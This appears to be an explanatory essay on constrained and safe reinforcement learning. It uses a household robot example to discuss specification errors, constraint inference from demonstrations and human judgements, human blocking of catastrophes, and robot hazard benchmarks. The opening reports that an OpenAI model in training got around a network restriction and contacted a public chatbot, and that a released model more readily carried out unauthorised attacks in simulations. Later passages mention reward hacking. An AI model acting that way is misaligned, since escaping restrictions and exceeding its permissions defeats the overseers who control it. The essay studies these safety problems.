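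Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a similar incident on September 20, in which a different OpenAI model, still in training, got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but training continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the already released GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

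OpenAI has not set a new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

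## Where constraints and intentions come apart

Even a method that enforces a constraint perfectly enforces only what someone specified. We call a policy *compliant* if it satisfies the constraint as written, such as a cost budget or a shield's rule. It is *safe* if it avoids serious harm, including harm that nobody listed. It is *faithful* if it does what the designer intended, which includes finishing the task and making the exceptions she would approve of. Our robot can have one of these properties and lack another.

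| What the robot does | Compliant? | Safe? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at S until time runs out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goes round V and runs over a sleeping cat's tail | Yes | No | No |
| Stays within its budget of breakages, but one of them starts a fire | Yes | No | No |
| Drives through V to bring a phone to an owner who has collapsed | No | Yes, on balance | Yes |

The first robot is as useless as the one stuck at A, but a test that counted only violations would give it a perfect score.

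The second robot obeys a rule that its owner added to protect the object at V. Before the rule, the robot always took the short route, so it never went near the cat, which sleeps on the long route. Now it takes the long route, with a return of 12 and a cost of 0, and puts the cat in danger. It doesn't wait three steps for the cat to move, because waiting would lower the return to 9 and neither the reward nor the cost accounts for the cat's safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a specification error, meaning that a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraint used to evaluate plans. It adds that a planner with a learned world model can also underestimate the cost, so that a plan meets the limit in the model but exceeds it in reality.

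The owner can add a rule about the cat, but the robot may then pass close enough to frighten it. The Alignment Forum page *nearest unblocked* describes the general pattern. When a designer excludes one behaviour, the best remaining option is often the most similar one that the exclusion doesn't cover. According to *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, that option may be just as dangerous.

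In the third case, the owner allows one breakage in ten trips and counts every broken object as 1. The object at V is usually a cheap glass, but one day it is a lit oil lamp. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected cost does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose also measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps as a fraction of the episode. In a 50-step episode, a run of 8 unsafe steps would score 0.16 and a run of 3 would score 0.06, even if the total costs were the same. This measure would detect a robot that lingers in a forbidden area, but it would give the glass and the lamp the same score because each breaks in a single step.

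In the last case, the owner has collapsed at G and the robot is carrying her phone. The short route through V saves four moves, and she would gladly lose the object there. A shield or a budget of zero would force the detour, but a penalty in the reward could do better. If the reward function subtracted 20 for each step of delay in an emergency, the detour would subtract 80, and a penalty weight of 5 would no longer keep the robot out of V. This works only if the reward function includes a term for emergencies, so someone has to define them in advance. Asking for permission would resolve many such conflicts, and one complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it sometimes didn't ask, but in this case the owner can't answer.

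### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Designers can write constraints by hand, infer them from demonstrations, or learn them from people's judgements. Inferring them from demonstrations could capture rules that people follow but never state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring the implicit constraints behind an expert's behaviour.

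The basic idea is that an expert who passes up a higher return must have had a reason. Imagine that a person carries trays from S to G ten times and always takes the long route. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares how probable such demonstrations are with and without a candidate constraint, and chooses the constraint that makes them most probable. If people choose routes with probability proportional to e^return, someone with no constraint would take the long route with probability

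e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁶) ≈ 0.018

Ten long trips in a row would then be almost impossible. If V is off limits and these are the only two routes, ten long trips are certain. A ban on V therefore explains the trays very well, but a ban on A or on B explains them equally well.

This calculation assumes that we know what the person was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), allows demonstrators to have different goals, as drivers do, as long as they all obey the same constraints.

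CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations, which are discounted totals of measurable quantities. It assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights and an unknown budget. Any mixture of two policies within the budget is also within it, because the mixture's cost is an average of theirs. The method therefore treats each demonstrator's feature expectations as a point and takes the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Every policy inside the hull satisfies the true constraints. The sides of the hull are linear inequalities, so they can serve as the costs and budgets of a new CMDP, which a standard algorithm solves for any new task.

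In a small example of what the guarantee covers, one person breaks 0.1 objects per trip and never scratches the floor. A second scratches it 0.4 times per trip and never breaks anything, and a third does neither. We know all three are within the owner's limits, but we don't know what those limits are.

| New policy | Breakages per trip | Scratches per trip | Inside the hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half mixture of the first two people | 0.05 | 0.2 | Yes |
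| The first person's breakages and the second person's scratches | 0.1 | 0.4 | No |

CoCoRL rules out the second policy, although each of its two rates matches that of an acceptable demonstrator. This caution is justified because the owner's limit might be 4 × breakages + scratches ≤ 0.4. The first two people would then be exactly at the limit, and the second policy would be at twice the limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be safe in general, because for any policy outside the hull, some costs and rewards fit all the demonstrations and make that policy unsafe.

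The safety guarantee holds even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks. If they are optimal, or nearly optimal in a particular statistical sense, and new tasks resemble theirs, the return lost to this caution shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate. With recordings of behaviour instead of exact averages, the guarantee becomes approximate, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many recordings.

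Lindner and colleagues also explain why inferring a reward and maximising it isn't enough. If an owner demonstrates the one-in-ten mixture of routes, any reward that makes this mixture optimal also makes breaking the object on every trip optimal, as a penalty weight of 4 did earlier. We also can't always infer one penalty and reuse it, because the right value depends on the length of the detour.

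In simulated gridworlds, CoCoRL always returned safe policies, while methods that inferred rewards did not. In a driving simulator, it learned constraints from left and right turns at a crossroads and applied them to driving straight on. It needed about 200 computer-generated demonstrations to earn high returns. The reward-inference method produced driving that usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and didn't keep safe distances. When CoCoRL's optimiser couldn't find a policy inside the hull, a default controller stopped the car before the crossroads and kept it there, which was safe but earned a return of 0.

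### What demonstrations cannot reveal

CoCoRL can enforce only constraints that its features can express. If the features don't include the cat, CoCoRL can't distinguish two policies that differ only in how they treat the cat. Lindner and colleagues list the need for suitable features as a main limitation, along with the assumption that every demonstration is safe.

Demonstrations also provide little evidence of prohibitions that nobody was tempted to break. For example, leaving the vase in the far corner alone doesn't make the task harder for the person with the tray. Demonstrations of many tasks include more temptations. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned from such demonstrations guarantees safety on unseen tasks.

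Even a clear refusal is ambiguous, since the person might take the long route out of habit or because she likes the view. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use only safe demonstrations. From these they first learn how the system moves, then simulate nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and treat it as evidence of what the expert considered off limits. Nobody has to carry out an unsafe action, whereas the main earlier method for learning from fixed data also needed examples that might break the rules. In simulated robot tasks, the new method learned safer constraints from less data. But the inference depends on the expert having wanted the extra reward, so the method could wrongly treat a harmless habit as a prohibition.

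*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different ambiguity. A careful expert told only to avoid accidents will also avoid every state from which an accident is inevitable. She would behave the same way if told to avoid those states too, so safe demonstrations can't show which constraint she was given. Qadri and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, the learner recovers the larger set, which includes the states from which an accident is inevitable.

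This helps when the machine and conditions stay the same, because the learned constraint already includes the braking distance that a shield's designer would have to calculate. But that distance depends on the brakes and the floor, so a constraint learned on a dry floor could fail on a slippery one, just like the dry-floor shield in the corridor example. CoCoRL's constraints did remain safe when the surrounding drivers changed from defensive to aggressive, possibly because its features included direct indicators of crashing and leaving the road, which mean the same thing in any traffic.

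### Learning from human judgements

People can also judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the cost function and the limit from preferences. *TraCeS* (2025) uses labels on whole episodes to infer which steps caused a violation.

Judgements can cover harms that no safe demonstration contains, but someone has to supply examples of those harms. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) notes that recordings of violations are hard to collect because robots usually operate in safe regions. The method in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) needs an initial set of safe and unsafe episodes, a template for the rule, and an expert to label episodes by hand, which the paper calls a considerable burden.

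In an early experiment, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured that burden. They wanted to train agents without a single catastrophe, meaning any action that the human overseer finds unacceptable in all circumstances. At each step, a person saw the agent's proposed action and could replace it with a safe one. The agent received a penalty whenever this happened. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained to imitate the person's decisions, took over for the rest of training.

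The tests used three Atari games, each with one outcome defined as catastrophic. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the human and then the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, down from 0.005 |

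In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, the agent eventually found situations that the blocker had not learned to recognise.

Comparison agents that received the penalty but were not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because of forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The blocker also worked for Pong agents with different designs, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

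Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The time was this short because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to stay away, it made only about one attempt in 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A more careful agent therefore takes longer to supervise in this way. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to discover all the ledges it could fall from, they estimate at least a year of human work. Their three games were also favourable cases, because the overseer could prevent each catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game.

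Later systems have made more use of each intervention, but according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most still rely on a human operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in. Its method gives those decisions to a second learned agent and keeps the human as a backup. This saves labour, but the second agent's judgement can differ from the person's.

### Similar movements with different meanings

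The robot arms described earlier had to avoid collisions, which sensors can detect, but many household harms involve no collision. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models on pairs of tasks, one safe and one unsafe, that need similar movements but differ in meaning. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a hob. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. If a robot fails the unsafe task, its result on the safe one helps to show whether it was being cautious or was just incapable of the movement.

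The researchers trained four models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, so there was no task reward to exploit. As they got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, although their training included no unsafe instructions. Nothing in the demonstrations indicated which of its possible movements the robot should refuse to make.

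Counting only completed harmful actions would have understated the problem. Chen and colleagues also recorded when a robot reached the point just before the harm, even if it then dropped the object. On the socket task, the model NORA reached that point in 62% of attempts and another model, VLA-Adapter, in 46%, although NORA completed the harmful action slightly less often (34% versus 36%).

One remedy was to add an equal number of automatically generated examples in which the robot receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the objects and then retreats. The table gives average results with and without these refusal examples.

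| Model and training | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks that reached the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, safe examples only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter, with refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0, safe examples only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0, with refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |
| π0 on a real arm, safe examples only | 46.0% | 39.6% | – |
| π0 on a real arm, with refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% | – |

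This is a large improvement, with no visible decline in performance on the safe tasks. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs that look and sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby, which suggests that the models had partly learned surface cues. On the real arm, hazardous handovers to a baby (played by a soft mannequin) fell from 82% to 0%. But the refusals came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, so these results don't show how a robot would treat a hazard that nobody had included.

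The other remedy left the robot's policy unchanged and used a separate vision-language model to classify each situation as safe or unsafe. If the situation was classified as unsafe, the robot held still. The model flagged 77% of the unsafe cases on average and wrongly stopped 10% of the safe ones. It flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but none of the cases of property damage or loss, a category that includes throwing away valuables. It also stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category.

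Chen and colleagues suggest that the robot models may have relevant knowledge from their original training, but that learning to move suppresses or bypasses it. The judge's success is weak evidence for this, because the judge was a different model.

### Whether constraints only move the specification problem

The earlier objection that constrained reinforcement learning merely moves the specification problem from the reward to the cost holds for hazards that the cost omits. Learning the cost from demonstrations or judgements doesn't help if none of them involve the cat. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit errors in its reward, as the boat in CoastRunners could.

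The usual reply is that prohibitions are easier to state than goals. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) calls constraints the more natural way to express safety requirements. Eckel and colleagues give the example of a heating system, where requiring a comfortable temperature and minimising energy use is simpler than combining the two in one number. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the argument beyond safety. It suggests that designers of video-game characters could list the behaviour they want as constraints and let an algorithm set the weights, instead of repeatedly adjusting a reward by hand.

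Another advantage of prohibitions is that the designer can deliberately make them too broad. A rule against entering any space that contains an object would protect the glass, the lamp and the cat, even if the owner had thought of only one of them. The robot would sometimes wait behind a laundry basket, but the owner would notice and could correct this without anything being broken. If the rules omitted a hazard, the owner might not find out until it caused damage.

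This works when a simple rule covers the harm and leaves room for the task, but much less well when the harm depends on meaning. A ban on handing anything to a baby would stop the robot from handing over a toy as well as a knife. A person told not to let the baby get hurt will know what to do. A robot needs something that recognises the danger from its camera images, and the results for *HazardArena*'s judge show how uneven that recognition still is. Qadri and colleagues similarly point out that it is easy to say an off-road vehicle should avoid ground that would flip it over, but hard to write a function that identifies such ground.

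A designer can solve this problem when she knows exactly how the reward differs from what she wants. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds that difference into the environment on purpose, so a cap on cost guarantees a bound on true performance. The owner of a real house can't derive such a bound for harms she hasn't thought of.

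Broad prohibitions also make the collapsed-owner case worse, because they block more of the actions an emergency might require. A blocker trained on people's judgements could in principle learn such exceptions, since a person watching the robot would let it drive through V with the phone. But in the earlier decisions used to train the blocker, she would have stopped that move every time.
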